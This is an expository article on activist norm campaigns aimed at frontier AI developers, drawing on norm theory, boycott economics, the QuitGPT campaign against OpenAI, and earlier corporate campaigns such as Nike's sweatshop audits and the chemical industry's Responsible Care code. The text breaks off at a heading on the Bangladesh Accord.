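# Norm campaigns aimed at AI companies

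## What a norm campaign against a company is

A norm campaign against a company is an organised effort to change what that company and others in its industry treat as acceptable conduct. Campaigners target the company directly. They publish reports about it, grade it, picket its offices, urge its customers to leave or its staff to speak up, and ask it to make commitments that no law requires. Activists have run such campaigns against oil companies, soft-drink makers and clothing brands for decades. More recently, a handful of groups have used the same methods against companies that build advanced AI, hoping to change how those companies test, release or limit their systems.

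Their main targets are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The nine included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

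### Norms and the people who promote them

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor ought to behave. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, emphasise the word "ought". A norm exists when breaking it draws disapproval. Every frontier developer buys specialised chips in huge quantities, but this is only an industry habit, because nobody would think worse of a developer that managed without them.

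This suggests that one way to find a norm is to look for excuses. In the 1990s the US government kept explaining why it had to continue using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. They also distinguish the norm from the conduct. If "the norm exists" just meant "people comply", nobody could ask whether norms change what people do.

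A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to persuade others to accept a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant wanted armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutrals, but he had to displace an existing norm among commanders that captured medics were spoils of war. New norms nearly always have to compete with an existing one. For AI developers, the existing norm is roughly that a technology company should ship good products quickly and beat its competitors to market, and many investors, customers and engineers think this is right.

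### Three stages, devised for states

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a few leading states to adopt the norm. If enough of them do, the norm reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which states adopt the norm largely because others have. The last stage is internalisation, when conformity becomes automatic and people stop discussing the matter. For example, few people today debate whether women should have the vote.

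Women's suffrage is also the example with the best numbers. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, twenty countries had adopted it, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no domestic pressure. Twenty was then about a third of the world's countries, and Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted them.

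It matters which states make up the third. A critical state is one whose refusal to adopt the norm would compromise its goal. For the land mine ban, support from Britain and France, which made mines, mattered more than support from a country that neither made nor used them.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments join a norm cascade without domestic pressure because leaders want their own citizens to see them as legitimate, want to belong, and want others to think well of them. Norm entrepreneurs use these motives by publicising the gap between what a leader has said and what the leader does.

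Norms don't always complete the sequence. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, but that norm never reached the tipping point. Critics have also found the model too linear. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) reviews work on norms that decayed after states had accepted them, and on norms whose meaning kept changing long after the cascade.

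### When the target is a firm

Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norm entrepreneurs mentions companies mainly in a footnote about an exception, the environmentalists who pressed McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich boxes. Others have since applied the model to companies. Segerlund's *Making corporate social responsibility a global concern* traces corporate responsibility through the model's stages. It places the cascade in the 1990s, when campaigners targeted Nike, and treats internalisation as only just begun.

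The economist David Baron uses the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts, as when activists press a company directly (Baron 2003, *Private Politics*). The term covers the contest for public support, the boycott, the bargaining that ends the boycott, and the upkeep of whatever arrangement the two sides reach. Because no court enforces the arrangement, someone has to keep monitoring whether both sides follow it.

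A company also answers to different people than a government does. Its owners expect a return and can replace the management. Customers can leave far more easily than citizens can. Staff can object from inside or resign. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how Greenpeace tried in 1995 to stop Shell from sinking Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the North Sea. German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations, the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board declared their outrage, and Shell gave up the plan that June.

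The biggest difference between norm campaigns against companies and those against states is the effect of rivals. A developer that holds back a model for three more months of testing may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that does not wait, whereas a state that gave women the vote lost nothing to neighbours that refused.

Tipping also works differently with so few companies. A third of nine companies is three, and it is hard to believe that the other six would adopt a norm because three had. If the norm is that nobody should build a certain kind of system until it is safe, then every company able to build it is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a single holdout defeats the purpose. Norms about openness don't require everyone to comply, since a company that publishes its test results does some good even if none of its rivals follows. Small numbers do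 help campaigners, who have only a few chief executives to persuade and can monitor all of them.

### Who campaigns, and for what

Research institutes such as the Future of Life Institute ask developers to adopt and publish stronger safety plans. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project, a US nonprofit, ask companies to keep the promises they have made, and draw attention when a company quietly edits one. Current and former employees ask for the freedom to raise concerns without retaliation, and sometimes for an end to a particular contract. Grassroots protest groups such as PauseAI ask for a halt to development of the most capable systems.

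PauseAI fits the definition least well. Da Rui and Fournes describe its strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They want a pause that rests on a binding international treaty, because they think some developers and governments are reckless and will never stop willingly. PauseAI uses protests, the largest of which drew 300 people in London, to show politicians how many voters care. Most of its work is therefore aimed at governments, even when its members protest outside a company's office.

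*Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how earlier American campaigners turned from government to firms after the surge of regulation in the 1970s subsided. Michael Brune, then director of the Rainforest Action Network, said that "we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government".

Some protesters against AI do address the companies. Carvao's *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy* describes a group in robot masks outside OpenAI in March 2026 urging its employees to quit, a demand the employees could meet without legislation.

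### Where the boundary lies

Campaigners are lobbying when they ask a legislator for a rule and litigating when they ask a judge for an order. When a government brings companies together and gets promises from them, the promises may be legally voluntary, but the companies are bargaining with someone who could regulate them if they refused.

A group can pursue the same aim by any of these methods. In 2000 Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases, as the refrigerant in its dispensing machines. Baron points out that Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. Instead it designed a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and invited the public to paste copies on the machines. Coca-Cola agreed to eliminate the gases by the 2004 Olympics.

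Three cases sit close to the line.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing and security. The government brokered the commitments, so this was not a norm campaign, but they could still produce norms. Once a company has published a promise, an outside group can press the company to keep it without any official's help, and that pressure is private politics.

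In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories work for the companies, but they were lobbying the government, and several of their own bosses signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he hoped the developers would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. A letter asking the companies to do that would have been a norm campaign.

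The hardest case is a company that announces a norm unprompted. In 1997 BP's chief executive called for action on climate change, and the company later set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. Greenpeace praised it. No boycott had forced BP to act, but Baron thinks it was partly trying to prevent one. An assistant to the chief executive more or less confirmed this, saying that petrol prices hardly differ between brands, so a company with a poor record might lose customers. Baron compares this to the presidential veto. Congress drafts its bills with the veto in mind, so the number of actual vetoes understates the president's power, just as the number of actual campaigns understates the activists' power.

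An announcement like BP's is not itself a campaign against anyone. The company may become a norm entrepreneur if it goes on to promote the norm to others. Deitelhoff and Wolf (2013), in *Business and Human Rights*, trace this change of role among former violators. The announcement also gives campaigners grounds to press the company to act on it. By 2001 there was a norm campaign against BP, whatever its motives had been in 1997. A Greenpeace campaigner told the *Wall Street Journal* that BP's green branding had given the group a reason to push it to fulfil its "implicit promises".

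### When a norm holds

The number of promises is a poor guide to whether they matter. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a norm stable as long as compliance stays fairly high and the actors bound by the norm still describe a breach as a breach. Both conditions are necessary, because constant violation weakens even a norm that everybody praises. A single flagrant violation can strengthen a norm if others condemn it.

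For companies, where the price of compliance varies so much from one occasion to the next, it helps to split this into four tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Statement: the company states the norm in public, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it has broken it.
2. Cheap compliance: the company acts on the norm when doing so costs it little.
3. Costly compliance: the company acts on the norm when breaking it would bring money, speed or a contract.
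4. Peer criticism: other frontier developers criticise the company when it breaks the norm.

Answering a questionnaire is one of the easiest forms of compliance. Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 completed its survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the turnout "shows that they care". That may be true, but a company that cared only about its grade would also have had a reason to respond.

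Pause pledges show why it matters whether compliance requires a sacrifice. A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or release if a stated danger level is reached without adequate safeguards. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. A company that states the norm but rewrites its promise before it has to pause has not strictly broken the promise, but it has not shown that it will make a sacrifice to comply either. Counting the rewrite as compliance would let any company avoid breaking a promise by changing it first.

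When AI companies criticize each other for breaking a norm, the criticism shows more about the industry than about any one company. Campaigners will object to a breach in any case, so their objections are weak evidence of what developers expect of one another. A rival's objection is stronger evidence, but it should be discounted somewhat because a company gains commercially when a competitor looks untrustworthy. It is most convincing when the rival is keeping the same norm even though doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

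The accused company's reply is also evidence of how strong the norm is. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann separate disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. A developer that answers "our promise did not cover this model" still accepts the promise, and such arguments often make the norm clearer. A developer that answers that such promises are pointless is disputing the norm's validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect that once this second answer becomes common, violations will spread and the other parties will stop calling them violations.

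## How outsiders gain leverage over a company

How much a company will sacrifice for a norm depends partly on what it would lose by refusing. Campaigners have no authority over the company, so they have to make refusing harmful to it. The basic rule in the literature on private politics is that a company concedes when the chance that a campaign will harm it, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds what it would lose by conceding.

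### The arithmetic of giving in

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, give a formal version. A campaign consists of a demand, a reward r that the activist promises if the company agrees, and a harm h that the activist threatens if it refuses. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit if it carries on as before, and π(x_D) for its profit if it meets the demand. It concedes when

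π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

so the reward and the harm together have to cover the profit that the company gives up.

Here the harm is certain. Baron and Diermeier also consider a company that fights back. The campaign then succeeds with probability θh / (θh + f), where θ is the strength of public support for the campaign, h is the harm, and f is how hard the company fights. When θh equals f, the campaign has an even chance. If the company then fights three times as hard, the chance drops to one in four.

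A campaign's leverage depends heavily on what it demands. Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign has a 20 percent chance of costing a developer $50 million in lost business, an expected loss of $10 million.

| Demand (all figures invented) | Cost of conceding | Expected harm from refusing | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | $2 million | $10 million | Concedes |
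| Delay a new model by three months | $400 million | $10 million | Refuses |
| Delay it while every rival delays too | $60 million | $10 million | Refuses |

The same campaign wins the disclosure rule but not the delay. Better organisation would not change this, because even if the $50 million loss were certain, the company would still be $350 million better off refusing. Most of the cost of a delay comes from rivals, so the cost falls if they wait too, but in this example it would still be six times too large for the campaign to succeed. One should therefore expect campaigns to win openness from AI companies long before they win restraint.

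### How exposed a frontier developer is

**Customers.** People can leave a chatbot in minutes. A working paper on the card payments of 174 million US consumers found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers for a year, and that consumers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes (Lisa, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, 2026). The economist Jason Furman thinks easy switching explains why the standard $20 subscription has not gone up in three years while the products have improved (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Jason Furman on AI contestability*, 2026).

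But only about 2.9 percent of consumers were paying for any major AI service in April 2026, so most boycotters have no payments to withhold. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that if ten million users left ChatGPT, about 500,000 of them would be paying subscribers, and OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is less than half a percent of the $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026. Business customers are worth far more and may find it harder to leave. The consultancy Fideres expects their switching costs to grow as they build workflows and agents around a single model.

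**Staff and recruits.** Few people know how to train a frontier model, and any of them can find work at a rival. A developer therefore probably has more to fear from anger among a hundred researchers than among a hundred thousand subscribers. Outsiders can't withdraw that labour, but they can make people embarrassed to work for the company.

Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 28 years of protests against US companies and found that they cut share prices by 0.4 to 1.0 percent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, BYU News reported. A protest could move Google's or Meta's share price, but both companies earn enough from other businesses to withstand a brief fall. OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares in June 2026, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026). An unlisted company has no daily share price for protests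 to lower, but it does have to persuade a few very large investors to keep paying for its computing. A planned listing also gives campaigners a moment when bad publicity does more damage than usual.

Organisations that deal with a company may react to a campaign more nervously than its customers do. *Blacklisted Businesses*, from Corporations and Health Watch, reports that after boycotts, politicians returned a larger share of donations from the targeted companies, Congress invited those companies to testify less often, and they won fewer government contracts. A frontier developer that sells to universities and government agencies is exposed to this kind of pressure. But a big buyer can also punish a company for being more careful than the buyer wants. In early 2026 the Trump administration moved to cut Anthropic off from federal work because Anthropic would not accept a contract clause without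 limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

**The threat of regulation.** A campaign can make a law more likely, and a company may concede to prevent it. Developers and their backers have plenty of money to fight regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit on elections), and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Such spending raises f in Baron and Diermeier's formula.

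### Why the responsive company gets the campaign

Baron and Diermeier give a reason for campaigners to target the company most likely to give in, rather than the one that behaves worst. A campaigner has to spend resources on inflicting harm only if the company refuses, so it can threaten serious harm to a company that usually concedes and seldom have to carry it out.

In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the threatened harm is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the company is of the responsive kind. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, that ratio rises from 1 to 4, so the campaigner threatens four times as much harm. The demand also rises. It starts from whatever the company already does, so a company with better practices faces a higher demand.

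A San Francisco march in March 2026 loosely fits this. Nearly 200 protesters asked AI companies to commit to a conditional pause, starting at Anthropic's headquarters and then going on to OpenAI and xAI, according to Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*. One of the organisers' complaints was that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge, a complaint they could make only because Anthropic had once made the pledge. The order of stops is weak evidence, though, because the organisers may have chosen it for a convenient route.

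One objection is that this punishes the more careful firm. It pays for its concessions, gets the bad publicity anyway, and may lose customers to a competitor that ignores campaigners. Campaigns also create what economists call a hold-up problem, because once a company has improved, the campaigner can demand further improvements. A company that foresees this has a reason not to improve, and Baron and Diermeier show that responsive companies have an incentive to pose as stubborn ones. If AI companies learned this from each other, campaigns would make the industry harder to influence.

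Improving early can be worthwhile for a company if campaigners have a reputation for leaving alone those that meet their demands. When there are several possible targets, each has a reason to do a little more than the others to avoid being chosen. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which companies bid with better conduct to be left alone. They find that this competition changes an industry more than a campaign against a single firm would.

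Some evidence suggests that people go easier on a careful firm. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* reports an online experiment in which participants playing a confrontational activist threatened a less aggressive campaign against a company that regulated itself than against one that simply maximised profit. Professional campaigners may be less forgiving because, unlike the participants, they have donors to impress and organisations to keep alive. The objection is serious against campaigners who choose a target only because it listens, but much weaker against those who say publicly which companies have done better and move on when a demand is met.

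### When boycotted companies concede

The best data on the model come from Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) used newspaper reports of US boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to study why some targets concede. A quarter of the targets conceded, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics. That figure is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the data exclude boycotts that no newspaper mentioned. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted heavy media attention, and especially when their reputation or sales had already been slipping.

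A second study, King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), examined how boycotts damage companies. King collected 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 189 targets in total, from five national newspapers. For each target, he compared the share price on the day of the announcement and the day after with the price expected from general market movements. He also counted further articles published over the next six months.

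On average, the shares fell about half a percent below the prediction. A large membership, a street demonstration or a celebrity supporter on the boycotters' side made no detectable difference to this initial fall. Shares in large companies fell further, while companies with spare cash, or with a high place on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies, lost less.

Boycotts by large organisations drew over ten times as much further press coverage as those by informal groups, and celebrity support roughly quadrupled coverage. The most admired companies also drew about four times as much as unranked ones. King suggests that journalists hold admired companies to a higher standard, which gives campaigners another reason to choose a well-regarded target. For each earlier article, the target's share price fell about 0.6 percentage points more on the next day of reporting. The coverage multiples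 rest on small counts, because no target in the sample received more than six further articles.

King thinks boycotts threaten reputations much more than revenue. In 2017 he told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that the best predictor of success is media attention, "not how many people sign onto a petition or how many consumers it mobilizes". People who denounce a company often keep buying from it or never bought from it. He also wondered whether boycotts had become so common that companies would do better to wait them out. So the harm in the model is mostly bad publicity, and it has to last long enough to worry managers.

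### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, is a fair test of the model. A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers runs the campaign, which tries to get people to cancel ChatGPT. It began in early 2026, after public records showed that Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers also objected to federal agencies' use of OpenAI's models. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work just as Anthropic was losing its place there, and the boycott became national news.

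In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the boycott's organisers demand that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. They also demand that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they would end the boycott only after verifying that both demands had been met.

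The QuitGPT campaign chose OpenAI as its target because it saw the company as weak. On its website, the campaign argues that OpenAI is losing money and market share, that its users "skew young and progressive", and that making an example of ChatGPT would therefore frighten other chief executives.

#### What the organisers counted

The campaign's headline numbers are pledges. TechRadar reported 17,000 on the website early on. Soon afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, the organisers claimed 700,000 commitments but put the number of people who had signed up to quit in the tens of thousands. By the time of the Psst.org interview, the figure was 4.5 million. According to a footnote on the website, someone has "taken action" if they have shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site, neither of which requires a ChatGPT account.

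The organisers estimated that 200,000 people actually cancelled, less than 5 percent of those they counted as having joined. Psst.org had not verified this estimate. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions come to $48 million a year. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no listed shares and therefore no market price.

#### What others measured

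Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, has better figures. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The organisers put the rise at "almost 600%". New US downloads fell by 13 percent that day and another 5 percent on the Sunday. Daily US users also fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, but part of that may have been a normal weekend dip, since the number was only 2 percent below the previous week's. Worldwide, daily use was rising again by Monday.

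The anger was real, but it passed quickly or was at least too small to noticeably reduce the total. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription. Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments, tracked about 28 million US consumers and found that OpenAI was still adding paying subscribers rapidly after the uninstalls, according to TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Gains Momentum Amid Feud with DOD*. Some people surely cancelled, but new subscribers outnumbered them.

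Anthropic benefited most. Its chatbot, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. According to Lee's figures, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic owed to the boycott. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but the steepest growth began in late January, weeks before the Pentagon deal, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) also credits Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and the popularity of its coding tool. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's lead over Google's Gemini was also narrowing before the deal. Many people who left ChatGPT on principle moved to Anthropic,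 whose dispute with the Pentagon was front-page news, so they may have been rewarding Anthropic as much as punishing OpenAI.

#### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, two days after the surge in uninstalls, OpenAI published new contract language. Under the new terms, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that the company should not have rushed it.

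OpenAI's concession was partial. It kept the clause that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", as Newser's *Altman* notes. For weapons, it relied on technical guardrails and on having some of its employees oversee safety inside the Pentagon. It also kept the contract, which was worth up to $200 million.

The organisers got less on donations. In June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the super PAC Leading the Future, after employees had pressed the head of global affairs about the group at a tense meeting. The company maintained that Brockman had given the money in a personal capacity. The boycott's organisers have since started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse money from the super PAC. The turn to candidates suggests that the organisers no longer expected to win this demand from the company alone.

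This roughly matches the model's prediction. OpenAI agreed to new wording within days, which was easy because the Pentagon was willing to accept it. Leaving the contract would have been expensive. Even if the organisers were right about 200,000 cancellations, the $48 million in lost subscriptions was about a quarter of what the contract might bring in, not counting the value of good relations with the government.

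The speed of the concession also supports King's view of how boycotts work. OpenAI changed the contract before any cancellations could have appeared in its accounts, so it was presumably reacting to the publicity. But the boycott was only one source of that publicity. Journalists, OpenAI's own staff and Anthropic's public refusal all added to the pressure in the same few days, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have changed the wording without QuitGPT. The boycott probably deserves some credit for a small change and very little for anything larger.

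The organisers attribute their growth to how little they asked of people. They cite the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's advice that the best boycotts are narrow and easy, and switching from one chatbot to another is both. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of the technology as a whole. He argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that all the frontier developers are knowingly taking irreversible risks without public consent. Such a boycott would not send customers to a rival, but it would be much harder to join, because many supporters would have to give up a tool they use at work. It would also give no company a reason to behave better than the others.

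## What anti-sweatshop and other corporate campaigns achieved

QuitGPT is less than a year old, so nobody can tell yet whether OpenAI's concession will last. Campaigns against shoe brands, chemical companies and egg buyers have run for much longer, so researchers have had time to check what changed in the factories and barns. Some raised wages or forced repairs to dangerous buildings. At least one produced a code of conduct but no other measurable change.

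### Nike, from denial to audits

Nike designs and markets shoes but pays other companies to make them. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) describes how Nike closed its American factories in the early 1980s, bought nearly all its shoes from Asia, and then urged its Korean and Taiwanese suppliers to open plants in cheaper countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s, more than 600,000 people were making Nike products, while Nike employed about 24,000.

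Critics had complained about conditions in these factories since the 1980s, but the damaging coverage came in the 1990s. Jeff Ballinger, who had grants from the US aid agency to study Indonesian workers at Nike's suppliers, published a short article about them in *Harper's* in 1992. CBS broadcast a report featuring him the next year. *Improving the Conditions of Workers* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) reports that *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Rolling Stone* all ran critical articles in 1994.

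Nike's managers at first denied responsibility, saying the workers were not Nike employees. In 1992 the company wrote a code of conduct that every supplier had to sign and post in its factory. Reports of abuse continued, including child labour in Pakistan and Cambodia. In May 1998 Nike's co-founder Phil Knight told the National Press Club that its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". From that year Nike raised the minimum age for workers to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, and made its shoe suppliers meet American indoor air standards.

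By then the argument had shifted to whether anyone could tell if suppliers were obeying the code. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had audited a Nike supplier in Vietnam, and the audit itself became a scandal. Critics pointed out that brands and suppliers pay the auditors, who want to be rehired. After several such scandals, Nike moved its most detailed audit from outside firms to its own staff, who announce their visits in advance. The Fair Labor Association, a body of companies, universities and nonprofits, inspects 5 percent of Nike's suppliers each year without warning, but it publishes the results without naming the factories. The Workers Rights Consortium, a rival monitor, argues that inspectors must be completely independent of both the brand and the factory.

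Suppliers that worked for several brands had to satisfy several codes of conduct. Some codes specified exactly where a fire extinguisher should hang, so managers moved the extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming.

### What happened to wages

The economists Harrison and Scorse used the Indonesian government's annual survey of manufacturers to test whether the campaigns helped the workers. The survey is compulsory and covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. Their analysis stops in 1996 because the currency crisis of 1997 disrupted the economy.

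Indonesia's government was also raising the minimum wage, which made the campaigns' effect hard to isolate. The minimum wage more than doubled in real terms, partly because the United States had threatened to withdraw trade privileges. But it applied to every industry, whereas the campaigners concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing, so Harrison and Scorse could compare changes in pay across industries. In 1996 dollars, average pay for unskilled workers at exporting textile, footwear and clothing plants rose from $623 a year in 1990 to $886 in 1996. At exporting plants in other industries it rose from $824 to $905, an increase $182 smaller than in the targeted industries.

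Harrison and Scorse made a second comparison within the targeted industries. They compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in districts where campaigners had focused on suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas with similar plants elsewhere. Real wages for unskilled workers rose an extra 20 to 25 percent in the campaign districts. Skilled workers' pay showed no such effect, as one would expect if the campaigns were the cause, since they did not address managers' salaries. *Moving Up or Moving Out* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the research, used exporters and foreign-owned plants in other industries as the comparison group and estimated the extra rise at 10 to 20 percent.

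Economists such as Jagdish Bhagwati had warned that such campaigns would lead to job losses. The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns had no detectable effect on employment. The average exporting plant in the targeted industries grew from 404 production workers to 766.

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, found that profits and investment fell at targeted enterprises and that smaller plants became more likely to close. Hiring at the surviving plants made up for the jobs lost, though this did not necessarily help the workers whose plants had closed. Nike had also begun shifting production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia, so some of the gains may not have lasted.

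The comparison assumes that wages in the campaign districts would otherwise have moved in step with wages elsewhere, but the districts that attracted Nike may have been unusual. The result held when Harrison and Scorse controlled for productivity, technology and changes in output. It remains the best evidence that a campaign against companies made a meaningful difference to the people it was meant to help.

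### What Nike's audits recorded

Nike gave Locke and his colleagues its own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries, data that outsiders rarely see. The most detailed audit scored a factory out of 100 for compliance with the code. The average first score among the 575 factories audited this way was 65, and scores ranged from about 20 to about 90.

Nike audited 117 of these factories a second time, and their average rose from 64 to 70. On that evidence monitoring works. But Nike's local compliance managers also gave each supplier a letter grade from A to D, based on everything they knew about it. Locke and colleagues compared the first and latest grades of 763 factories:

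| Change in grade | Factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 165 | 22% |
| No change | 323 | 42% |
| Worsened | 275 | 36% |

The two measures conflict, and the letter grade is probably more accurate. The audit relied heavily on company records, and factories knew the date in advance. Nike's staff told the researchers that suppliers were learning to prepare their documents and perhaps to coach their workers, but that this didn't fool the local managers. But Nike had also become more demanding over the years, so some of the fall in grades may reflect stricter grading.

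The wage gains that Harrison and Scorse found came before 1997, when Nike launched the first of its own audit programmes. So pay rose while reporters and protesters were watching, and the elaborate auditing that followed achieved much less. The studies of wages and of audits measured different things in different places, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that the hard part is getting a company to set up a compliance department.

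Conditions were better in factories that Nike's production and quality staff visited frequently, even after the researchers excluded compliance staff's visits from the count. These visitors often helped a factory reorganise its work, which reduced the last-minute rushes that cause excessive overtime. Factories in countries with stronger legal institutions also scored higher. *Does Compliance Pay*, a later study by Distelhorst and Locke, found that buyers gave factories a small reward for coming into compliance, about 4 percent more orders.

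### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The American chemical industry wrote its own code, Responsible Care, in 1989, as public opinion turned against it. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies also damaged the reputations of careful ones. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public believes lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Frontier AI would fit all three descriptions.

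*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes how the code worked. The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its 180 or so companies, which produced most of the industry's output. The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not require any specific cut in pollution. Each company set its own targets, and could in theory meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. It assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but never did.

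King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. In their main model, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. When they compared each plant only with itself over time, the programme made no detectable difference.

This was awkward for the industry but not conclusive, because companies choose whether to join. If those whose pollution was hardest to cut joined to learn from the others, they would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, pressure from local politicians over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. That would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure would not directly make Dow clean up in Louisiana. Using such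 variation across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6 percent a year, so joining set plants back by roughly a year.

King and Lenox suggest that a code can make things worse by acting as a smoke screen. Without one, companies respond to public anger in their own ways, and outsiders can see which of them are serious. Once every company has signed the same principles, campaigners can no longer tell which ones to press.

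The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered the criticism by citing international praise for the code and a new security programme that outside parties would verify. The plan for outside verification rather supports the critics. Lenox also told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Pressure therefore seems to have worked, with no added effect from membership of the code programme.

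### The Bangladesh Accord, a binding contract

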